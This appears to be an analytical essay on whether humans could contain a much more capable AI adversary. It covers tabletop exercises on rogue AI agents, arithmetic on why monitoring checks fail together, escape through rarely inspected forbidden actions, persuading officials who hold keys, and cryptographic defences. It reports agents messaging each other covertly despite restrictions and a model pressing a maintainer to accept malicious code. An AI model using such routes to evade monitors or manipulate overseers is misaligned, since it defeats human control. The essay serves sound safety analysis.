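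No government has yet faced an AI system that was trying to take control, so the nearest substitute is a rehearsal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the research organisation RAND ran in four two-hour sessions over two months, starting in spring 2025. About 50 people played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The sessions required no preparation.

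In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The participants had to advise the president on how to respond and prevent further attacks. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

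Identifying the attacker became the central difficulty because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. If China had launched the attack, the participants considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. If advisers who were 60% sure that China was guilty acted on that belief, they would run a 40% risk of confronting a country whose help they might urgently need.

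A clever adversary could leave evidence that pointed to someone else. The participants looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These measures gain time even if nobody has identified the culprit.

The participants also found that the state had less control over infrastructure than it seemed to. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but did not know which those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies, some of them foreign, make and run many of these systems, so officials would need their cooperation within hours. In one session, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to contact those companies.

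Many participants thought that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. Their view reflects the scenario at least as much as the state's real chances, because the designers had already decided that the agents had spread across the world. The exercise also did not test whether any particular countermeasure would have worked. It is better evidence of what officials would lack in a real incident, including a response plan and people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system.

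Later exercises used a more familiar adversary: human criminals, whom the police could arrest. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a government-backed AI model to carry out cyberattacks.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, identifying who was responsible took a week. Anthropic took far longer to find incidents in its own files. A deadly attack would prompt a faster search than a false tip did, but agents running on strangers' computers might leave no files to search.

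## Is there a capability gap beyond which the weaker defender must lose?

The companies involved in the incidents of 2026 were slow to notice them, but once people read the records, they could understand what the agents had done. A more capable adversary might win more often, as a stronger chess player does, and the defender could compensate with extra checks. Or it might act in ways the defender would not recognise as harmful even while watching, and then extra checks would be useless.

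### Gradual decline

Chess ratings offer a simple model of a defender that loses more often as the gap grows. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system behind them. Under his formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Suppose that each check on an adversary, such as an audit or a review of its records, is like one of these games without the draws, and that one success is enough to stop the adversary. A defender 400 points behind, roughly the gap between an International Master and the world's best player, succeeds in one check out of 11, or about 9%. If the checks are independent, 25 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 800 points behind, each check succeeds about 1% of the time, and the defender needs 232.

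| Rating gap | Chance that one check succeeds | Independent checks needed for a 90% chance of success | Innocent actions stopped, if each check has a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 4% |
| 200 | 24% | 9 | 9% |
| 400 | 9% | 25 | 22% |
| 800 | 1% | 232 | 90% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 2,304 | nearly 100% |

Once the gap is large, every extra 400 points multiplies the number of checks the defender needs by about ten, so doubling the checks makes up for only about 120 points. A defender whose budget doubles every year could keep pace with an adversary that gains 120 points a year, but would fall behind one that gains 200.

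False alarms worsen the defender's position. The last column assumes that each check wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions and that a single flag stops an action. At 800 points, the 232 checks stop harmful and innocent actions equally often, so the defender would do as well by blocking nine out of ten actions at random. A gradual decline can therefore end in outright failure, when alarms no longer help the defender distinguish harmful actions from innocent ones. With fewer false alarms per check, this would happen only at a larger capability gap.

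Elo's formula never gives the weaker side a zero chance, however wide the gap. He designed it for people who play the same game by the same rules, so we can't use it to learn whether a real adversary has moves that the defender doesn't know exist.

### Why real checks are not independent

Twenty-five auditors who read the same falsified ledger will all miss the theft, and 25 copies of one AI monitor will probably share its blind spots. Suppose an adversary has two kinds of plan and uses each half the time. Every check has an 18% chance of catching the first kind and no chance of catching the second. Each check still catches 9% of attempts on average, so a defender who tested the checks one at a time would not notice the shared blind spot. But 25 checks would now stop only about 50% of attempts, instead of the 91% they would stop if they failed independently, and no number of checks could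 stop more than half. An adversary that knew which plans the checks missed would use those every time.

A defender can look for this problem by running two checks on the same practice attempts. In this example, both checks would catch the same attempt about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.8% if they were independent. The test works only if somebody has thought to include the kind of plan that the checks miss.

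Carlsmith points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that checks can also fail because they are too few or come too late. Suppose an AI system needs five forbidden actions to copy itself out of a company, and reviewers inspect one action in a thousand. The system would escape unseen 99.5% of the time. If it needed 1,000 forbidden actions, reviewers would have a 63% chance of inspecting at least one, but a system that took them all in a short burst might be gone before anyone responded. Even if reviewers inspected everything a new system did in its first weeks, one that misbehaved only rarely, at random moments, would probably do nothing wrong in that time.

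Carlsmith considers these shortages less fundamental than other problems, because a developer with enough computing power can run fast automated monitors on everything. He is right as long as the monitors can recognise what they see.

### Plans that humans could not invent or could not recognise

Carlsmith sees superhuman strategies as the central difficulty. These are plans that humans could not have thought of in advance or cannot recognise while they are carried out. People can't block a plan beforehand if they could not have thought of it, but a guard might still catch the adversary in the act. If people can't recognise a plan in progress, guards can't stop it, so the defender must block it beforehand. Carlsmith finds it extremely plausible that some plans have both properties, in which case humans on their own have no defence, however many checks they use.

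Many plans succeed without being superhuman in either sense. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions that OpenAI agents under evaluation messaged each other through an old wiki website, despite restrictions on such activity. The defenders had not closed this route, although a person could easily have thought of it, since spies have long left messages in places that nobody watches. Anyone who read the messages could see what the agents were doing.

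A defender can also face more possible plans than it can block, even when it is as clever as the adversary. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The second robber could have invented any of the plans, but there might be too many for him to block, and most might look innocent until it is too late.

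Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century studying the complete design of an air conditioner. They would still not know why cold air came out, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody had discovered yet, and adding more inspectors would not help. If an AI system knew comparable facts about computers, biology or human psychology, people could watch everything it did and still not understand what its plan would do.

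Not every task has such a threshold. In noughts and crosses, a memorised list of replies is enough to avoid losing to any opponent. Computer security, persuasion and military strategy are not solved games, and nobody knows how many moves they contain that a weaker defender could not recognise.

### The case for collapse

The classic writers on superintelligence expect that a capable enough system would find such moves. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom on attempts to keep one locked up: "sooner or later, it will out." Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building a superintelligence with methods anything like today's would kill everyone on Earth.

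Critics often ask these writers to say exactly how the AI system would win. Yudkowsky usually answers that a novice playing a leading chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. A novice who could predict them would play as well as the program. So the lack of a convincing story about how an AI system would win is little reason to think it would lose.

This is a good answer to the demand for details, but it assumes that both players start with equal forces. In the odds games against Leela, the result depended on how much material the program gave up. To predict the winner of an unequal contest, we need to know how large the capability gap is compared with the weaker side's head start. People have an enormous head start over any AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the real world has no fixed set of pieces, so a cleverer player can create new ones.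 Much of the dispute is about whether it could do so before anyone noticed.

The *Superintelligence FAQ*, which loosely adapts Bostrom's 2014 book, considers a defender who takes no chances and confines a superintelligence to an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. The FAQ calls this system "possibly safe but definitely useless". If people use its cure for cancer, they will be injecting millions of patients with a chemical it designed. If they never use its answers, another team will eventually build a second system and be less careful.

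The cave suggests that cleverness alone doesn't force the defender to lose. The thirteenth-century inspector could have smashed the air conditioner because he didn't understand it, and a jailer can refuse every request from a brilliant prisoner. The defender becomes vulnerable when it wants something from the adversary that it can't check. Police rarely want anything from a fugitive, but companies build AI systems to use their work.

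How fast the gap grows also matters. The *Superintelligence FAQ* compares two hypothetical schedules for AI progress on an IQ-like scale. On the slower one, AI takes 50 years to go from an average person's ability to Einstein's. On the faster one, it takes one year, and AI is far beyond Einstein five years later. If the defenders' success rate falls gradually as the gap grows, a slow schedule gives them time to notice and add checks or stop building. If their defences instead fail suddenly once the gap reaches a certain size, even a slow schedule may give little warning, because their checks could go on catching ordinary attempts until the AI makes one that the defenders don't recognise.

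### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

Carlsmith expects that people would need superhuman help of some kind to reliably block superhuman strategies. He finds it worryingly plausible, though not obvious, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining a decisive advantage.

If this hypothesis is true, any group of AI agents strong enough to contain a superintelligence could also take over by cooperating. People would then be relying on the agents' goodwill, or on their inability to coordinate with each other and with the superintelligence.

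The hypothesis could be false in several ways. The superhuman help might come from specialised software that has no long-term goals, such as a program that finds security flaws. Many somewhat weaker AI systems might together do the work of a stronger one, especially since recognising a dangerous plan is often easier than inventing it. Ordinary tools could also help, if people can verify that they work as intended. In some fields, defence may be easier than attack. For example, a mathematical proof that a program has no flaw of a certain type holds however clever the attacker is.

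Carlsmith still advises scepticism about any safety plan that depends on blocking every route to takeover open to a full superintelligence. He is more hopeful about AI systems near human level, because people could recognise more of their plans. People could keep those systems in check for a while and use their work to learn how to give later systems safe motives. He also points out that blocking only some routes can help. If doing so cuts a takeover's chance of success from 90% to 40%, an AI system that would lose a lot by failing has more reason not to try.

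Even near-human systems could cross the threshold in some fields before others, because their abilities are uneven. A system that was mediocre at politics could still write an attack on a computer network that no human reviewer would recognise. So the answer may differ by field, with no single gap at which defence fails everywhere.

### Can institutions control the passage from capability to power?

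Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that a large capability gap must lead to the weaker side's defeat, arguing that institutions can control how capability turns into power. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists several ways to do this without relying on an AI system's good intentions. Organisations can audit and monitor the system, install circuit breakers that halt it automatically, verify parts of it mathematically, and give it only the access each task requires.

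The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example in which capability seems to have bypassed institutions altogether. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, posted a design to a cryptography forum and became a multibillionaire by keeping a large store of the new currency. No bank or government had to approve. But the fortune took many years to grow because it depended on millions of other people choosing to use Bitcoin, and nobody is known to have spent most of it. Nakamoto's money might have bought a lot of influence, but it has not been tested against a state that wanted to stop him.

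In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the position for a period in which they expect rapid AI progress. They argue that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They call the opposite belief, that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, technological determinism, and observe that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics share it.

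The drug example also exposes a gap in the argument. A company waits for clinical trials because it needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug, but someone who wanted to release a poison would not seek approval. Slow institutions restrain an adversary only at the points it has to pass through, and an adversary in a hurry will look for a route to power with few of them.

Kapoor and colleagues rely on more than delay. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents as well as prevent them, and they call this resilience the most neglected defence. Their approach works best against adversaries whose plans work through markets, workplaces and governments, where many people have a say. It offers less protection against an adversary that could do decisive harm with a few computers and one laboratory.

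### What if the defenders' tools improve too?

In one of the two endings of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI system secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030 and then kills nearly everyone within hours. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

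Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate infection alerts by a factor of three, and modest help for the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, and he puts the likely range at 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles, but for measles that is true only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would still leave each case infecting more than one person, and the disease would spread.

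Buterin argues that computer security depends on who has the tools. If an attacker alone had a superintelligent program for finding flaws, it would find a great many. But if developers had similar programs, they could find and fix the flaws before releasing their software. Buterin acknowledges that most security experts are less optimistic. He also argues that a person facing a superhuman persuader would be in trouble alone, but might cope with help from a loyal AI system that was almost as capable as the persuader.

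He argues only that an AI system that already held a strong position would have good reason not to start such a war if its attack had a high chance of at least partly failing. This is a lower and more realistic standard than a clean human victory.

All this depends on three conditions that Buterin sets out. Local authorities must control physical security and be independent of the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

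Most of this would be unavailable in the AI 2027 scenario, because the most advanced AI systems end up on the same side. If people had to rely on those systems to design their filters and sensors, the systems could supply faulty ones. Having many AI companies might not help much either, since they train similar models on similar data, and those models might have similar aims.

Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. Whoever discovered it could use it to find all the other improvements first and then take over.

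So Buterin also believes in a threshold, but he measures the gap between the leading AI and the next best ones. Since the defender's tools count towards the gap, his reply gives reasons to think the gap might stay small, but it doesn't show that a defender could survive a large one. If he is right, it would be dangerous for any single company or country to build a long lead, even with good intentions.

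### Hobbes, Hume and Hart on equality

Philosophers have long asked how much inequality a political order can survive. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in the way that matters most, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. So nobody is safe enough to do without a government. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, but his evidence, that nearly everyone is satisfied with their own share of wisdom, is weak.

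In most of the cases described so far, the weaker side relies on a secret plot or an alliance, and both could fail against a superintelligence. A plot is hard to hide from a system that reads everyone's messages, and a skilled persuader could turn allies against each other. An AI system may also be harder to kill than Hobbes's strongest man, who had only one body, because destroying one copy may leave a thousand others running.

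In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He said that relations with them would not amount to society, because humans would command and the creatures would obey. His test is whether the weaker party can punish the stronger one for mistreating it. People currently pass that test easily with AI systems because they can switch them off.

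Hume then considered women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. He thought that men, when united, had enough physical force to maintain this tyranny everywhere, but that women could commonly break up the men's alliance and win a share of men's rights. A weaker side can protect itself by dividing the stronger one, so people facing many capable AI systems would be much safer if those systems had different aims.

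H.L.A. Hart treated vulnerability and approximate equality as separate conditions. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. If people were like that, he wrote, the most obvious reason for a rule against killing would disappear. An AI system with hidden backups would have similar protection, even if it were no smarter than a person.

All three writers describe a threshold of power, and none of them says how much extra intelligence somebody would need to cross it. Their theories suggest watching other facts, such as whether people can still hurt, divide or do without the AI systems around them. A country could lose those abilities by coming to depend on quite ordinary AI, and might keep them against a much more capable system that had no independent source of computers or electricity.

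### Checks that fail together

Rost thinks modern theories of government also rest on this assumption of rough equality. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) calls it "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Citizens can demand reasons because they can follow them, and can judge an official's record because they can tell good results from bad.

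Central banks show how checks can work when the capability gap is limited. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers, but they can still see whether inflation has met its target, question the bankers with help from staff economists, and appoint someone else when a term ends. One check can fail without disabling the others, so a bank that explains itself poorly still has to testify, and its governor can still lose the job.

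Under what Rost calls a radical gap, the checks fail together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the agent's work. If legislators can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning, publishing it doesn't help them, and neither does testimony, since they can't tell a sound answer from a misleading one. They may still be able to dismiss the superintelligence, but they won't know when they should, and it may be able to stop them. In the earlier arithmetic, a wider gap increases the share of plans that every check misses, so adding checks helps less even though the defender needs them more.

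Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. His example of the first kind is a risk score that American judges used in sentencing. The company that sold it kept its workings secret, but a person could have understood them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score in *State v. Loomis* (2016), on condition that they received warnings about its limits. Better research tools might also reveal an AI system's hidden reasoning, but they would not help with reasoning that is beyond human minds. Rost expects a superintelligence to do a lot of such reasoning, since its advantage comes from thinking in ways people can't.

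His argument is about a superintelligence that holds a limited public office and at least tries to do its job. Containing an adversary is harder because the adversary may be working against the checks, but it is also easier in one way, because the defender only has to stop certain outcomes and doesn't have to justify the adversary's decisions to the public.

Rost's use of "radical" is also somewhat circular. He applies the word to the point at which overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough to sustain the ordinary checks. The checks therefore weaken beyond that point by definition, and the definition does not help in finding the point beforehand. The claim that the checks weaken together is more substantive, and it is convincing for any check that depends on understanding. But a cap on a data centre's electricity does not depend on anyone's understanding, so it could keep working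 after the reviews and hearings had failed.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

By December 2026, AI had overtaken human mathematicians on some of the field's most famous problems. In November, a proof found with AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had worked on since 1859. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

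Mathematicians had failed for decades to find that argument, yet people could check it once they had it. In Carlsmith's terms, AI in mathematics has produced ideas that humans did not generate but can recognise. This is encouraging for defenders, but a proof is an unusually favourable case because its author wants readers to follow every step, unlike an adversary, who would want them to miss at least one.

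AI is much less impressive at ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported in November that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. In the same month, Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

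Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended tasks. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

A single rating can't summarise this mix of strengths and weaknesses. A mathematician trying to contain a current AI system would be far worse than it at proving theorems but often better at running a long project. Taking control of a state would be a long project with many setbacks and no correct answers to check against, so for now the most dangerous plans require skills that AI systems lack. When researchers introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

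## Can safeguards work without matching the adversary's intelligence?

Rost's argument doesn't apply to physical limits, such as a cap on electricity, that work without anyone understanding the adversary. In the 2025 RAND report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences against a superintelligence on such limits, which constrain any mind.

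Information theory limits what anyone can learn from a signal, computational complexity limits how quickly anyone can solve certain problems, and physics limits what anyone can do with matter and energy. For example, an AI system that knows how to make a better chip still needs a factory to build it.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker. Engineers start with a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker can do, and combine building blocks such as ciphers into a system that people can still use. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their proposal a hypothesis. They hope it will make attacks take more time and resources and be easier to detect, but they do not promise perfect defence.

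### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI adversary called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a layer of protection each time.

AIvan searches the computers it has access to and finds the key Alice and Bob use to encrypt their messages. Alice and Bob then move the key to a device with no network connection, so AIvan needs someone or something to get physically close to the device.

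Electronic devices also give off faint radio signals, and a skilled listener can sometimes use them to work out what a device is processing. Alice and Bob therefore put their devices in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

AIvan can still copy the encrypted message in transit. If AIvan can break the encryption in common use, perhaps with a large quantum computer, the defenders switch to post-quantum algorithms. These rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly.

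AIvan might then discover mathematics that breaks the new algorithms too. Finally, Alice and Bob use a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message, which they destroy after one use.

The first two layers are leaky. In 2018, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel got data out of an offline computer inside a Faraday cage. Malware on the computer varied the processor's workload to change its magnetic field, which passed through the metal because its frequency was low. The method carried up to 40 bits a second over a metre or so. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in under seven seconds, but a terabyte, roughly the size of a leading open model's weights, would take more than 6,000 years. The cage therefore protects a model well, even though it protects a key poorly.

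### How a one-time pad works

Suppose Alice wants to send the word WAIT. She and Bob met earlier and each took a copy of the key, a long list of random letters. The next four letters in the key are QKZD. She numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message. When a total is above 25, she subtracts 26.

| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
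|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | W (22) | A (0) | I (8) | T (19) |
| Key | Q (16) | K (10) | Z (25) | D (3) |
| What Alice sends | M (12) | K (10) | H (7) | W (22) |

Bob subtracts the key and reads WAIT. AIvan sees only MKHW. Trying every possible key doesn't help it, because HCQS would give FIRE and URTH would give STOP. All 456,976 possible keys are equally likely, and each possible four-letter message fits exactly one of them.

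For any message *m*, the probability that Alice would send the text *c* = MKHW is therefore P(*c* | *m*) = 1/456,976. Since this is the same for every message, P(*c*) is also 1/456,976, and Bayes' rule gives

P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) × P(*c* | *m*) / P(*c*) = P(*m*).

If AIvan thought before intercepting the message that there was a 70% chance it was WAIT, it should still think so afterwards. It has learned only that the message has four letters, and Alice can hide even that by making all her messages the same length. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof of this in 1949, and it makes no assumption about how fast or clever the reader is.

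It does assume that the key is random, secret and never reused. Venona succeeded because Soviet printers broke the last condition. If Alice uses one key for two messages, AIvan can subtract one encrypted text from the other. The key cancels out and leaves the difference between the two messages, from which a good codebreaker can often work out both.

The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. If AIvan correctly guesses that the message is WAIT, it can replace MKHW with VSQH, which Bob will decrypt as FIRE. AIvan doesn't need to know the key beforehand. To prevent this, Alice can add an authentication code, a short check value that she computes from the message and a second one-time key. If the code is well designed, AIvan can do no better than guess, and intelligence doesn't help it guess a random number. If a weapon fires only on a random 20-digit code and locks after three wrong attempts,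 an attacker who tries to guess the code has three chances in 10²⁰.

Authentication is probably more useful than secrecy against a rogue AI, because the AI could do more harm by giving orders to machines than by reading letters.

Two embassies could easily use one-time pads. A courier can carry a one-terabyte drive, which holds enough random key for 100 million messages of 10,000 characters each. But a shopper can't meet the owner of every website to exchange drives, so nearly all encryption on the internet uses short keys and relies on something weaker than Shannon's proof.

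### Limits that people have proved and limits they assume

RSA, a widely used encryption method, would fail if someone could quickly split a very large number into its prime factors. Nobody has proved that this is difficult. Cryptographers trust RSA because many able people have spent decades looking for a fast method without finding one that runs on an ordinary computer. Their failure is good evidence that RSA is safe from attackers as clever as they are, but much weaker evidence that it is safe from a superintelligence.

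Physics can at least rule out brute force. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature. For an ordinary computer at three degrees above absolute zero, just counting through every possible 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, nearly 30 billion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. An attacker therefore has to find a shortcut, and we can't determine from physics whether one exists.

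Experts can be wrong about such shortcuts. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must make *n* yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices, or show that this is impossible. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that even the best method needs about 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some constant *c* greater than zero. The new algorithms need fewer, because their exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

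The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not weaken deployed encryption. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Nobody could write down such a puzzle, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, because mathematicians have known since the 1980s how to factor numbers in less than exponential time. But many results about which problems are hard did assume the hypothesis and have lost that support.

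Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, adds that the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP. The P versus NP question, still open in early December, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The one-time pad is safe whether or not P equals NP. But if they were equal, and the solving method were fast in practice, almost any encryption with a short key would fail, because it is easy to check whether a guessed key is right. A proof that they are not equal wouldn't guarantee that such encryption is secure. It would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, but a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

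A more practical warning came within weeks, in a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). It confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not publish their methods or name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods, is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

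AIvan's third stage, in which commonly used encryption fails, had therefore begun to look realistic about a year after RAND's report. The defenders' answer at that stage, post-quantum algorithms, now also looks slightly less secure. In November, Anthropic showed several cryptographers a new quantum attack on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind the main American post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that against those standards the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far from practical. But the group expects someone to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

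CIRG recommends moving to the new standards anyway. It also encourages combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, and building systems so that operators can quickly replace any scheme that fails. Combining schemes helps because an attacker must break both, but an attacker that is much better at mathematics might well break both at about the same time.

### Persuading the people with the keys

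AIvan can bypass the mathematics if it can persuade Bob to read the message aloud. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people side channels, meaning ways around a security system. They note that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker. They propose requiring several people to approve a sensitive action, or splitting a secret among them so that no one person can reveal it.

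If five officials must all agree and AIvan has a 20% chance of persuading each one, its chance of persuading all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, provided the outcomes are independent. If the same argument works either on all of them or on none, the chance is still 20%, and the other four officials add no protection.

Even a little of this shared weakness makes it much more likely that all five officials will give in. Suppose that 5% of the time AIvan finds an argument that works on everyone, and that otherwise the officials decide independently. If each still has a 20% chance overall of giving in, AIvan's chance of persuading all five is about 5%, more than 150 times what it would be if they always decided independently. An adversary might also show all five the same false evidence of an emergency, and each would approve the action in good faith. Officials are a better safeguard if they get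 their information from different sources and can't see each other's votes.

Failed attempts help the defender if officials report them and someone acts on the reports. If each official who refuses has an even chance of reporting the approach, and all five decide independently, there will be at least one report about 92% of the time.

Requiring unanimity also slows down legitimate decisions. If each official has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, all five will be reachable only 59% of the time. Letting any three of the five approve raises this to 99%, but it also raises AIvan's chance of success from 0.03% to 5.8%, even if the officials are independent. Unanimity is therefore better suited to launching a weapon than to shutting one down.

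Nobody knows the chance of persuading an official. The best-known test is the AI-box experiment, which Yudkowsky began in 2002. He played a confined superintelligence and tried, in a text conversation, to get another person to agree to release him. By his account he won three of five games, all against people who had been confident they would refuse. He has never published the conversations, and five games are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a human can sometimes succeed.

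Larger experiments have tested how well AI systems change ordinary opinions. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 Americans debated either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that didn't end in a tie. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer their answers. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, whether it argued for right or wrong answers.

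In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The same methods also tended to make their claims less accurate, which gives a defender who checks facts more errors to find.

All three experiments asked people for opinions or quiz answers, which they could change with little consequence. An official who would lose her job for opening a vault has much more reason to resist, and she can ask a colleague before deciding. But the models were from 2025 or earlier and had only a short conversation with each person, whereas an adversary inside an organisation could work on its staff for months. At least one model has already tried to persuade someone who controlled access to a system. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried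 to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

### Can defenders harden the world in time?

Human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater would build on. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably got in on portable drives that people carried inside. Thieves regularly get past strong encryption by tricking someone into giving up a password. A superintelligence could presumably defeat such safeguards too.

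The number of targets is another difficulty. An adversary that wanted to frighten humanity into submission could look for weaknesses in nuclear arsenals, laboratories that handle dangerous germs, water supplies or self-driving cars. Defenders would have to protect all of them, because the attacker needs to breach only one. If the adversary discovered a new kind of weapon, the existing precautions might not apply at all.

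Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that security has never depended on perfect barriers. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, fits this view fairly well. Its makers needed years of work, detailed knowledge of the plant and probably human helpers. They slowed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, and outside researchers found the worm in 2010. But delay is valuable only if the defenders use it, and an attack on centrifuges leaves more time for a response than a weapon that kills people.

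The response to the cryptographic weaknesses gives a rough idea of how fast defenders can act. The US government published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024 and originally gave federal agencies until 2035 to adopt them. A 2026 executive order changed the deadline to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now plan to do so by the first half of 2027.

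Fear can evidently shorten a schedule a lot, but even two of the world's most capable and best-informed companies need months to replace one type of component that already has a tested substitute. A hospital with old equipment will take longer. Faster replacement can't protect messages that have already been sent, because, as the US National Security Agency warns, adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can. If AI abilities leap ahead in a few months, most of the world will still be using the old safeguards.

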